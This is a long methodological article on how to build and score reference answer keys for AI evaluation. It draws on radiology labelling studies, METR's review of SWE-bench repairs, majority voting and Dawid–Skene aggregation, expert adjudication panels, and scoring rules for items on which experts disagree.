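An agreement of 83% is only eight percentage points above the 75% that an AI that flags nearly everything would reach by chance. The kappas in the study are lower than those in the table because Shah and colleagues used three categories: no damage, damage in one region and damage in several.

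With only 36 knees, the 95% confidence intervals run from −0.11 to 0.28 and from −0.13 to 0.45, so the difference between 0.10 and 0.15 is no evidence that the AI agrees better with the radiologist. The choice of standard still changes the number of false alarms, which is 13 by one and 6 by the other. Neither count is clearly right. A surgeon has a narrow view of the joint and may operate weeks after the scan, when the damage may have changed. The radiologist saw only one series of images for each knee instead of the full examination. The AI was also trained on labels by radiologists and trainees at the same institution, so it may apply their threshold for calling a knee damaged.

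### Labels taken from written reports

Radiologists write reports to inform the doctor who requested an image. Software can turn those reports into labels for hundreds of thousands of X-rays, too many for experts to label by hand at a reasonable cost. Whether outsiders can trace a label back to its report depends on the collection. The public collection MIMIC-CXR includes the report with each image, but Rafferty and Rajan (2025) point out in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* that for another large collection, ChestX-ray14, neither the reports nor the labelling software is public.

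The labelling software can misread a correct report. Rafferty and Rajan give the example of a patient with lymphoma and a fever whose doctor wanted to check for pneumonia. The radiologist concluded: "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia." The software marked the X-ray as positive for pneumonia.

Better software would remove only part of the problem, because people who read the reports correctly also disagree with people who look at the images. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared labels from the two sources on 500 chest X-ray studies. One radiologist labelled the summary section of each report. Five radiologists labelled the images without seeing the report or the patient's history, and their majority vote determined each label. Across eight labels, the average kappa was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how the researchers counted uncertain findings. Agreement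 was highest for tubes and other devices, at 0.74.

All three kinds of failure occur in these 500 studies. In one, the radiologist who wrote the report overlooked fluid around the lung, so the authority was wrong. In 223 studies, the images were positive for a widened central chest shadow but the report labels were negative. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the labelling rules, which required the person reading the reports to mark only the most specific condition and leave broader ones blank. The researchers then counted blanks as negative.

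Other disagreements arose because the radiologists writing reports were answering a different question from those labeling images. In 101 studies, the image labels showed an enlarged heart and the report labels did not. Patients in intensive care have repeated X-rays, and radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless something important has changed. By contrast, 49 studies were positive for fluid in the lungs by the report and negative by the image. Radiologists who had seen earlier X-rays wrote that the fluid had decreased, while those who saw a single image judged that there was too little to mark as positive.

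Outright errors seem to be the smaller part of the problem. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) covers 1,000 chest X-ray studies. In 194 of them, the report label was abnormal but the image reviewers found nothing wrong. Borderline findings and technical issues such as the patient's position explained some of the disagreements, and outright errors were rare.

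Jain and colleagues also trained a language model to predict the image labels from the text of a report. Its predictions matched the image readers' labels better than the radiologist's labels of the same reports did. Much of the difference between report labels and image labels must therefore follow a pattern that software can learn, and a model under evaluation may have learned it too.

The choice of label can change which model looks best. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had two consultant radiologists label 650 X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals without the reports, then label the reports without the X-rays. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. The team also labelled 735 MIMIC-CXR X-rays in both ways. Models' scores and rankings changed with the label source, and for some conditions the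 model that did best on one set of labels failed on the other. The researchers scored models by AUC, which does not change merely because one set of labels has more positive cases, so the changes reflect which patients are labelled positive in each set.

Report labels may be more reliable for coarser questions. *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* found that they agreed with an expert consensus on whether an X-ray was normal or abnormal, with a kappa of 0.94. But the 194 disagreements in *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* concerned much the same question, so an evaluator can't assume that coarse labels are reliable without checking some images.

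Some evaluators use a radiologist's whole report as the answer key and have software score how closely a model's report resembles it. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, tested whether writing style alone affects such scores. They used a language model to rewrite radiologists' reports in other common styles. Radiologists compared 480 rewritten reports with the originals and found that 98.8% kept their clinical meaning. The team then scored nine AI systems that write chest X-ray reports. With one established scoring method on MIMIC-CXR, shortening the passages about normal findings in the reference reports moved the system CheXOne from third place to first and Libra from first to second. The diagnoses had not changed, so the original ranking partly measured which system wrote most like the radiologists at one hospital.

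### Tests attached to one accepted code change

A developer who fixes a bug usually adds tests so that the bug can't return unnoticed. SWE-bench Verified reuses these tests as its answer key. The tests run automatically, and anyone can look up the original change in the project's public history. But the tests check only what one developer thought to check, in the way that developer chose. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives examples of tests that reject correct repairs. A repair can also pass the tests without being fit to use.

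METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how often repairs pass the tests but fall short of a project's standards. METR, which evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project's code. They reviewed 296 AI-written repairs for 95 issues from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. The repairs came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR asked the maintainers to review each repair almost as they would in their normal work, without telling them whether a person or a model had written it.

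The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted and approved only 68%, so their review is a noisy answer key too. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% approval scores 50%. With this adjustment, approval averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score (35 points without it), and roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests would not have entered the project.

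Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers reject acceptable repairs from models as often as they reject acceptable ones from people. This is a reasonable guess, but some maintainers may have recognised the human repairs, which were already in their projects. If so, the true baseline is below 68% and the adjusted gap is too large. Even then, the wrong baseline would not explain the whole gap, because maintainers also rejected repairs for serious defects.

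How to improve the key depends on why the repairs were rejected. Some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests didn't measure. Others passed the tests even though they failed to solve the reported problem or broke other code. More tests could catch many of these functional defects, but evaluators would still need some form of review to judge whether the code was well written.

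Changing the answer key has a larger effect on METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers' decisions. The exact values are unstable because the benchmark has few long tasks, but for most of the models the horizon was much longer under the tests. Maintainers' approval rates also seemed to improve more slowly than benchmark scores, but this difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the models that were the best at their release.

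Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do. The gap may also be smaller for newer models. The result is relevant to people who take a benchmark score of 60% to mean that a model can resolve 60% of a project's issues.

### Questions to ask before adopting a source

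An evaluator can answer most of the following questions by going through a small sample of items by hand.

- What decision did people make with the source? If it differs from the evaluation's question, the evaluator should describe a case in which the right answer to one is the wrong answer to the other, then count such cases in the sample.
- What does a blank mean? A condition missing from a report or a bill may be absent, or merely unimportant on that day. Someone should check a few blanks before the key turns them all into "no".
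- Did the authority have the same information as the model? Earlier X-rays, a CT scan or a conversation with the patient can make an answer correct but impossible to reach from the model's input.
- Could the model's output have influenced the record? If clinicians see a sepsis alert and order antibiotics in response, a key that uses antibiotics as a sign of sepsis will tend to confirm the alert.
- Did any of the competing models train on the same source? Such a model may have learned the source's habits along with the task, and its lead may disappear under another key.
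- Would the authority give the same answer again? Resubmitting a few items without saying that they are repeats gives a rough idea, as METR's 47 human repairs did.
- Does the ranking hold with a second source? The evaluator can get answers from another authority for the sample and score at least two models against both. If the order changes, the evaluator should use the source closest to the decision that the score will inform, and name that source next to the score.

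## Combining expert answers by vote or by discussion

An evaluator who has no single source to rely on can ask several experts to answer each item, then choose the reference answer by majority vote or by resolving their disagreements through discussion. Either method can correct one expert's mistake, but neither can correct a mistake that all the experts make, because nobody objects to it.

### Counting votes

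To build a majority key, the evaluator chooses the experts, writes their instructions, and has each of them answer every item without seeing the other experts' answers or the model's. The most common answer to each item goes into the key. The evaluator should decide before counting what to do when no answer has a majority. Three experts using a five-grade scale can each choose a different grade, and an even-numbered panel can split evenly. On an ordered scale, the evaluator can use the median grade.

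Voting helps a lot if the experts make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of three experts is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. This rises to 94.2% with five such experts and 98.0% with nine. The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect in 1785. Voting lowers accuracy on questions that mislead most experts. If each expert is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%.

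An evaluator can also require more than a bare majority. In *Ran Score* (2026), a study of how to score AI-written radiology reports, six radiologists labelled 450 chest X-ray reports, and an answer needed at least four of the six votes. If each radiologist were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, this rule would give the right answer on 90.1% of yes-or-no items, the wrong answer on 1.7%, and a three-three tie on 8.2%. Dropping the ties would leave an answer key with few errors, but it would also remove many of the hardest items.

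### When experts share mistakes

Experts are seldom fully independent, because they learn from the same textbooks and teachers and look at the same blurred image. Suppose every expert gets the same tenth of the items wrong, and their errors on the rest are independent. If each expert is still right 80% of the time overall, a majority of three is right on 86.9% of items and a majority of five on 89.0%, but no panel of any size can exceed 90%.

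Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of raters and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the raters always err together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and their answers were scored against the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent raters. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, at the same error rates, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 items, and they were wrong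 on 9.1% of those.

Some of those errors may be defensible readings, since people disagreed about many of the sentences. But the models were worth only 2.67 votes even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer. Using models from different companies didn't help much, and each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from two companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives shared training data as one reason to expect such dependence.

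Human panels did better. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. This estimate is probably too high, because the labels came from the same crowd whose vote set the answer key, so a misconception shared by most of the crowd would not count as an error. An evaluator can reduce shared errors by recruiting experts who trained in different places, but can't measure those that remain without outside evidence of the right answers.

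### Weighting the votes

A plain vote gives a novice as much say as a specialist. One remedy is to weight votes by seniority. In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026), two senior stroke physicians and four medical students reviewed disputed facts from patients' records. Each physician's vote counted 0.7, and the students' votes counted 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. On a yes-or-no question, two physicians who agree outvote all four students, so the students affect the result only when the physicians disagree. The weights were based on the reviewers' experience, which may be a poor guide to accuracy on a particular task.

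If the evaluator knew each rater's accuracy, the best weight for each rater's vote would be the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right. A rater who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. That rater's vote exactly balances the votes of two independent raters who are each right 75% of the time, because their odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1. But measuring accuracy seems to require the answer key that the evaluator is trying to build.

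Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way around this problem while working on errors in patient records. Their algorithm estimates the answers and the raters' accuracy together:

1. Start with a provisional answer to each item, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the provisional answers as correct, and estimate how common each answer is and how often each rater confuses one answer with another.
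3. Use these error patterns to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) gives the formulas for a simple version with yes-or-no items, in which each rater i has a single accuracy, pᵢ. Step 2 sets pᵢ to the average probability that the algorithm currently assigns to rater i's answers. Step 3 calculates the odds that an item's answer is "yes" by multiplying together pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) for each rater who said yes and (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ for each rater who said no.

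The full algorithm can treat a rater as more reliable on one kind of item than on another. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example where this overturns a two-to-one vote. Raters A and B put an item in category 1, and rater C puts it in category 2.

| | If the truth is category 1 | If the truth is category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all items | 0.20 | 0.80 |
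| Chance that A answers 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Chance that B answers 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Chance that C answers 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |

The probability of category 1 is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%. It is this low partly because category 1 is rare. If the two categories were equally common, the probability would still be only 34%, because A and B often choose category 1 wrongly and C seldom misses it.

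### When the algorithm beats a plain vote

The algorithm improves most on a plain vote when raters differ widely in skill. Suppose 101 people answer yes-or-no questions, and five are always right while the other 96 guess. A plain vote is right only about 70% of the time. With enough items, the algorithm can identify the five because they always agree with one another. Gao and Zhou prove a general version of this result for large crowds.

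Dawid–Skene also helps when raters make different errors on different kinds of item. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations with three labels per item. With five expert and seven mediocre annotators, a plain vote recovered 85.4% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 88.7%. In a separate simulation where error rates depended on the true category, a plain vote recovered 79.4% and Dawid–Skene 88.1%. Simulations in *STABLEVAL* (2026) also favour Dawid–Skene when some raters are strict and others lenient, as is common on expert panels.

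Li (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, found that truth inference methods beat simple baselines only when items had three or fewer labels or when many of the raters were unreliable. With five or more labels from mostly careful raters, most of them did worse than a plain vote.

*The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact condition for when a majority vote is the best way to combine answers to yes-or-no items from independent raters who all have the same error rate. No method can improve on the vote if the share of "yes" items lies between that error rate and one minus that rate. For raters who are right 80% of the time, this means between 20% and 80%. Outside that range, the majority answer can be more likely wrong than right. For example, if 8% of patients have a disease and two of three such raters say that a patient has it, the chance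 that they are right is 26%.

Dawid–Skene can also do worse than a vote. Gao and Zhou describe a panel with two kinds of specialist, each good at one type of item and guessing on the other. If one type is much more common, the algorithm gives more weight to the specialists in that type and then adopts their guesses on the rare items. A benchmark that mixes many common conditions with a few rare ones could have this problem.

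Shared errors are a more general problem, because the basic algorithm treats raters' mistakes as independent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI raters, two of which share much of their training data. A method that assumes independence counts the pair's agreement as two pieces of evidence and chooses the wrong label, even with the correct error rates for each rater. On Kohli's sentence task, Dawid–Skene scored 70.7%, slightly below the plain vote. If most of a panel holds the same misconception, the algorithm will rate the one expert who doesn't share it as less accurate.

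### Settling disagreements

Adjudication normally starts like a vote, with each expert answering independently. The evaluator then sends back the items on which the experts disagree. The experts either meet to argue over each item openly or read each other's anonymous written comments and answer again. The process ends when everyone agrees or after a fixed number of rounds. If the experts still disagree, the evaluator can take a vote, appoint an arbiter, or accept that discussion cannot settle the item.

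Studies give arbiters very different amounts of power. In *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, a study from Egypt, three ophthalmologists graded each photograph of the retina. Unless all three agreed, one of two consultants with at least 14 years' experience decided the grade and could overrule a two-to-one majority. In *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography*, a third reader graded the images on which two ophthalmologists disagreed about the presence of disease, and the researchers took the median grade, so the arbiter's grade counted the same as the other two.

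Calling a third reader only for disputes saves work. Two independent experts who are each right 80% of the time will disagree on 32% of yes-or-no items. If an equally good third expert decides those, the answer key is right 89.6% of the time, the same as with a three-person vote, but each item needs an average of 2.32 readings instead of three. With an arbiter who is right on 95% of the disputed items, the key would be right 94.4% of the time. But the first two experts agree on a wrong answer for 4% of items, and the arbiter never sees those. To catch some of these errors, an evaluator has to send the arbiter some unanimous items too.

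### What can go wrong in a discussion

Discussion helps when one expert has noticed something the others missed, but it does harm when colleagues defer to someone senior or insistent who is wrong. Hiding names and having everyone record an answer before the discussion both reduce the pressure to defer. The evaluator should keep those first answers so that others can compare a vote based on them with the final key and see who changed their mind.

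Anonymous written comments can still influence the people who read them. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical experts and fact checkers separately adjudicated possible errors in AI-written medical text. One explanation the study offers for differences between the two groups is that the first annotators' comments swayed the medical experts more. Another is that the medical experts drew on clinical knowledge that the fact checkers lacked. To separate these explanations, an evaluator could ask some adjudicators to answer before they see any comments.

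A panel may also agree because its members are tired, or because the rules require a consensus. Limiting the number of discussion rounds and allowing the panel to leave an item unresolved make this less likely. If each expert is asked to point to the evidence for an answer, such as a particular lesion in the image, the others can check it.

Discussion takes more time when experts are less reliable, because they disagree on more items. Three independent experts who are each right 80% of the time will disagree on 48% of yes-or-no items, compared with 14% if each is right 95% of the time.

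### What a majority of eye specialists missed

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared individual grades, votes and discussion on photographs from screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Three retina specialists independently graded the photographs on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative (the most advanced stage). They then discussed every photograph they disagreed on, partly in writing and partly in live sessions, until all three agreed. Their final grade was moderate or worse for 210 of the 1,813 photographs clear enough to grade.

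Before the discussion, the individual specialists had found between 74.4% and 82.1% of those 210 cases, with specificities of about 99%. Their majority vote found 88.1%, close to what would be expected if their errors were independent. Of the 25 cases it missed, 22 had a majority grade of no retinopathy. Across the whole scale, discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 images, raising it on 97 and lowering it on 16. If the final grades are right, the majority key had a key error rate of 6.2% for exact grades, which gives a score ceiling of 93.8%.

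A majority vote among careful specialists misses so many cases because it counts an image as negative whenever only one of the three graded it as moderate or worse. Each specialist missed about a quarter of the cases but very rarely raised a false alarm. If their errors were independent, a rough calculation gives such an image about a 40% chance of being a true case. In a discussion, the specialist who saw the lesion can show it to the others.

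Krause and colleagues also had three general ophthalmologists grade the photographs. A retina specialist then examined the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the final key. Missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, explained 36% of the differences. Another 20% came from artefacts that looked like disease, such as dust on the lens, and 16% came from confusion between microaneurysms and small haemorrhages.

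Overlooked lesions do not explain every change. The specialists began with different ideas of where one grade ended and the next began, and they agreed on more precise definitions as they worked. Some of the 25 cases may therefore reflect a new boundary, which another panel might have drawn elsewhere. The specialists had no independent test to confirm their final grades, and it is also a problem to compare panel members with a consensus they helped to form.

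The researchers also scored an AI system against the adjudicated key. The counts below are for moderate or worse retinopathy.

| | Cases missed, of 210 | False alarms, of about 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of ophthalmologists | 34 | 31 |
| Majority of retina specialists | 25 | 10 |
| AI system | 6 | 123 |

Because the researchers had set the AI to be very sensitive, it missed far fewer cases than the specialists' majority but raised about 12 times as many false alarms. Agreement with the final key on the full five-step scale was measured by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. The AI scored 0.84, while the ophthalmologists ranged from 0.80 to 0.84 and the specialists from 0.80 to 0.91.

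### Better tuning labels and a better test key

Krause and colleagues used adjudicated grades to build the test key and, with a separate set of 3,737 images, to tune the AI, which means choosing settings such as the resolution of its input. The journal version, *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018), reports that the AUC for moderate or worse retinopathy rose from 0.934 to 0.986 with adjudicated tuning labels and higher-resolution images. The 2017 version gives the starting point as 0.942. The new system also had more training data and a newer design, and it combined ten models. The researchers report no otherwise identical system tuned on majority grades, so the contribution of the adjudicated tuning labels is unknown.

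The effect of the test key is easier to isolate, because they scored the same three systems against both keys:

| Test key | Original system | Original system, higher resolution | Full new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Adjudicated consensus | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

Switching from the majority key to the adjudicated key lowered the AUC of the two older systems by 0.010 and 0.018 and left the new system's unchanged. The systems ranked in the same order under both keys. Improving the system had a larger effect, raising its AUC by 0.034 against the majority key and 0.044 against the adjudicated key.

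The choice of key mattered more for detecting mild disease. When the image resolution was raised, the AUC improved by less than 1% against the majority key but rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated key. A microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less of a low-resolution image and about seven pixels of the sharper one. The majority had often overlooked these lesions, so if a system detected them, its correct answers would be scored as errors. A developer with only the majority key might have concluded that higher resolution wasn't worthwhile.

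### Where discussion improved on voting in chest X-rays

Discussion makes a panel's members agree with each other, so a fair test of discussion needs a second panel for comparison. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had two panels of radiologists check 1,100 chest X-rays from hospitals in India for six findings. The three readers for each X-ray came from a pool of four radiologists in one panel and a separate pool of five in the other. After reading the X-rays independently, the members of each panel discussed their disagreements online for up to two rounds, with names hidden and the order of readers shuffled. A majority vote settled any remaining disagreements.

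The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. The first column of figures compares single readers from the two panels, and the other columns compare the panels' combined answers. Under the "any reader" rule, a finding counts as present if at least one of the three radiologists reports it.

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any reader | After discussion |
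|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs, moderate or worse | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Voting improved agreement for all six findings. Discussion clearly improved on the vote for only two, fractures and fluid in the lungs. It made little or no difference for an enlarged heart, airspace opacity and pneumothorax, and agreement on nodules fell slightly. One panel often marked possible nodules as "hedge" instead of "absent", and the analysis counted a hedge as present.

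Radiologists can easily overlook a fracture, but they usually accept it once someone points it out. In the panel that the researchers followed most closely, every dispute about a fracture ended with the radiologists marking it present, so the "any reader" rule worked just as well as discussion and needed no further readings. With fluid in the lungs, radiologists see the same faint markings but disagree about whether they are enough to count. Discussion gave them a chance to bring their thresholds closer together, although agreement was still low, with an alpha of 0.44.

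Each panel usually reached agreement quickly, and two rounds settled 88% of disputes. But the two panels sometimes reached different answers. After discussion, one panel still called more images positive than the other for every finding except fractures, by 25 to 66 images per finding. On one X-ray, both panels argued over a possible pneumothorax. One unanimously decided that it was there and the other that it wasn't, so at least one panel was wrong.

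### Remote panels and the ETDRS scale

Discussion is easier to arrange when the experts don't have to meet. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, had five panels of three retina specialists grade the same 499 photographs. One panel met in person. The other four worked online at times that suited them, passing each disputed image from one specialist to the next until they agreed. Two of the online panels also used a rubric covering specific features of the disease, and they needed fewer rounds to agree. Agreement between each online panel and the in-person panel, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.921 to 0.963.

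These high figures are good evidence that specialists can adjudicate online without a meeting. The panels could still have disagreed about some patients who needed treatment, because quadratic weighting on a five-step scale counts an error of one grade only one-sixteenth as much as an error of four grades. In the study by Krause and colleagues, the specialists' majority had a weighted kappa of 0.91 with the final key but missed 11.9% of the moderate or worse cases.

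*Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale* (Domalpally, Trane and colleagues, 2018) compared three ways of grading images on a finer, 12-step scale from clinical trials. Readers with more than ten years' experience graded images of 129 eyes. In the first workflow, two people read each image and a senior reader settled any discrepancy. In the second, three or more people read each image and the majority grade stood. In the third, one person read each image, with checks on consistency. The team ran each workflow twice to see whether it gave the same grades.

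All three workflows had a weighted kappa above 0.8, and the majority vote had the highest. But the majority vote classed 11% of eyes as ungradable, compared with 1.5% for the other two. If those eyes were the hard ones, leaving them out could have raised the majority vote's kappa. Domalpally and colleagues recommend two readers with an adjudicator as the gold standard because this workflow has high agreement and loses little data. That is a sensible reason to choose a workflow for a clinical trial, but it doesn't show which workflow gives the right grade most often.

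Agreement alone cannot establish that answers are correct. As Passonneau and Carpenter point out, two people who always give the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions agree perfectly. Low agreement is also hard to interpret. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), new radiologists regraded 50 X-rays for signs of arthritis and moved 28 of them out of their original category. The old labels may have been poor, but the new panel also graded more severely on average, so the two groups may just have used different thresholds.

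### When to vote and when to discuss

A vote is usually enough if five or more competent people answer each item and their mistakes are mostly random slips. It is also enough for many rankings, as in TREC's tests of question-answering systems. For findings that are easy to miss but obvious once seen, an evaluator can try the "any reader" rule, which accepts a finding if at least one reader reports it, before arranging a discussion, as long as the readers seldom raise false alarms.

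Discussion is worth the extra effort when a small panel is likely to overlook something that one member could point out to the others, and missing it would matter to a patient or user. It is also more valuable when evaluating strong models, because errors in the answer key account for a larger share of their recorded failures.

An evaluator who isn't sure whether to use a vote or a discussion can collect independent answers to the whole set, take the majority answer for each item, and have the panel discuss a random sample of perhaps 100 disputed items. If the discussion rarely changes the majority answer, the evaluator can keep the vote's results. If it changes many answers because experts had overlooked something, the panel should discuss the remaining disputed items too. If the experts mostly argue about where to draw the line between one answer and another, they can write down a rule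 and grade the items again independently, which may save them from having the same argument hundreds of times.

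## Scoring questions on which experts disagree

Experts sometimes still disagree about a question after both a vote and a discussion. If the evaluator puts only one answer in the key anyway, a model can lose a point for an answer that a competent expert would give. Other scoring rules avoid this problem but have their own drawbacks, and the best choice depends on why the experts disagree.

### Why experts disagree

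Experts sometimes disagree only because some of them have made a mistake, such as overlooking a lesion or misreading an instruction. A better answer key removes this kind of disagreement, because all of them would accept the correct answer once someone pointed out the mistake.

Experts also disagree when information is missing, because they make different assumptions about it. A photograph of a mole doesn't show whether it has grown since last year. A larger panel can't supply that fact, so the evaluator has to add it to the item or accept "can't tell" as an answer.

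Sometimes people disagree because the categories are vague. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, gives an example from GoEmotions, a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments that people labelled with emotions. Five people labelled the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and no two gave the same answer. One chose excitement and joy, and another chose gratitude. The evaluator could define each emotion more strictly, but the answer key would then be for a narrower question.

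Finally, experts may have different values. Two moderators can understand a joke the same way and still disagree about whether it is harassment. A clearer definition may not help much. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou et al., 2021) cites a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement. If the majority vote is used as the reference answer for such items, it reflects the more common view on one panel, and a different panel could reverse it.

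It is often hard to tell from the answers alone which of these causes is behind a disagreement. For *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) asked two dermatologists to review skin cases whose labels were especially uncertain. The dermatologists attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a few cases to annotators' mistakes. This was a small, informal exercise, but it suggests that more careful labelling would have settled only a few of those cases.

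### Four ways to score the same answers

Suppose three raters answer 100 yes-or-no items. They are unanimous on 60 and split two to one on the other 40. A model gives the unanimous answer on 57 of the 60 and the majority answer on 30 of the 40. The model's score depends on how the evaluator treats the split items.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 57 + 30 | 87% | How often does the model give the most common answer? |
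| Drop split items | 57 / 60 | 95% | How often does the model match the raters when they all agree? |
| Credit by share of raters | 57 + 30 × ⅔ + 10 × ⅓ | 80.3% | How often would a randomly chosen rater agree with the model? |
| Any rater's answer counts | 57 + 40 | 97% | How often does the model give an answer that at least one rater gave? |

The choice of rule can also change which model scores higher. Suppose a second model matches 59 of the unanimous answers but 20 of the majority answers on split items. It beats the first model if the evaluator drops split items (98.3% to 95%) or accepts any rater's answer (99% to 97%). It loses if the evaluator uses the majority answer (79% to 87%) or gives credit by share (79.0% to 80.3%).

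Accepting any rater's answer is a poor rule for yes-or-no items, because both answers to a split item count as correct. If raters split on 40 of 100 items, a model gets those 40 points whatever it answers, and random guessing would score about 70%. The rule works better when there are many possible answers and the raters have chosen only a few of them, as with a long list of diagnoses.

Credit by share has a maximum of 86.7% in this example, because even the best answer to a split item matches only two of the three raters. The evaluator should report this maximum next to the score, or readers will take 80.3% to mean that the model failed a fifth of the test. A model can also agree with the raters more often than they agree with each other. Two raters chosen at random agree on all 60 unanimous items but on only a third of the split ones, so they agree 73.3% of the time overall. A model that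 always gave the majority answer would agree with a random rater 86.7% of the time. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) use simulations to dispute the common view that agreement between annotators is a ceiling on a model's performance.

Dropping items on which experts split gives a clean test of the questions with settled answers. Like dropping tied votes, it tends to remove the hardest items, and Gordon and colleagues object that it also hides opinions that users still hold. But filtering doesn't always make a test easier. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started with 716 cases labeled by three dermatologists and kept the 318 that all three had found clear enough to grade. The researchers then dropped 240 of these because they could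 not reliably reconstruct each dermatologist's answer from the public data. The dermatologists had been less confident and had agreed less about the remaining 78 cases than about the 240 dropped.

Keeping the split items in one overall average causes a different problem. On a yes-or-no item that divides experts evenly, a skilled expert's answer and a coin flip will each match half of the experts. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the general point that when the reference answers are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone labelling at random. Good and bad models will therefore get similar scores on a benchmark with many such items. Reporting separate scores for unanimous and split items avoids this without leaving out any results.

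### Keeping the division of opinion

A soft label records the share of raters who gave each answer to an item, instead of a single answer. If two raters say yes and one says no, the soft label is 67% yes and 33% no. Majority voting removes this disagreement, so Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) advocate keeping it in the data this way, an approach they call perspectivism.

If a model states probabilities, the evaluator can score it by how close they are to the soft label. Suppose 67% of raters call a comment toxic, and one model gives that label a 67% chance while another gives it 99%. The first model matches the soft label, and the second is 32 points off. But a website that removes comments when the chance is above 50% would remove this one in both cases, and the same third of the raters would object. Gordon and colleagues therefore argue that matching the distribution of opinion is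 not enough for a system that must make a single decision. Credit by share suits such a system, and comparison with the soft label is suitable when users see the probabilities.

Three raters also give only a rough estimate of how opinion in a profession is divided. If 80% of experts would answer yes, about half of three-person panels would unanimously answer yes, and one in ten would have a majority for no. A soft label based on so few votes can show complete agreement when the profession is divided, or favour the minority view.

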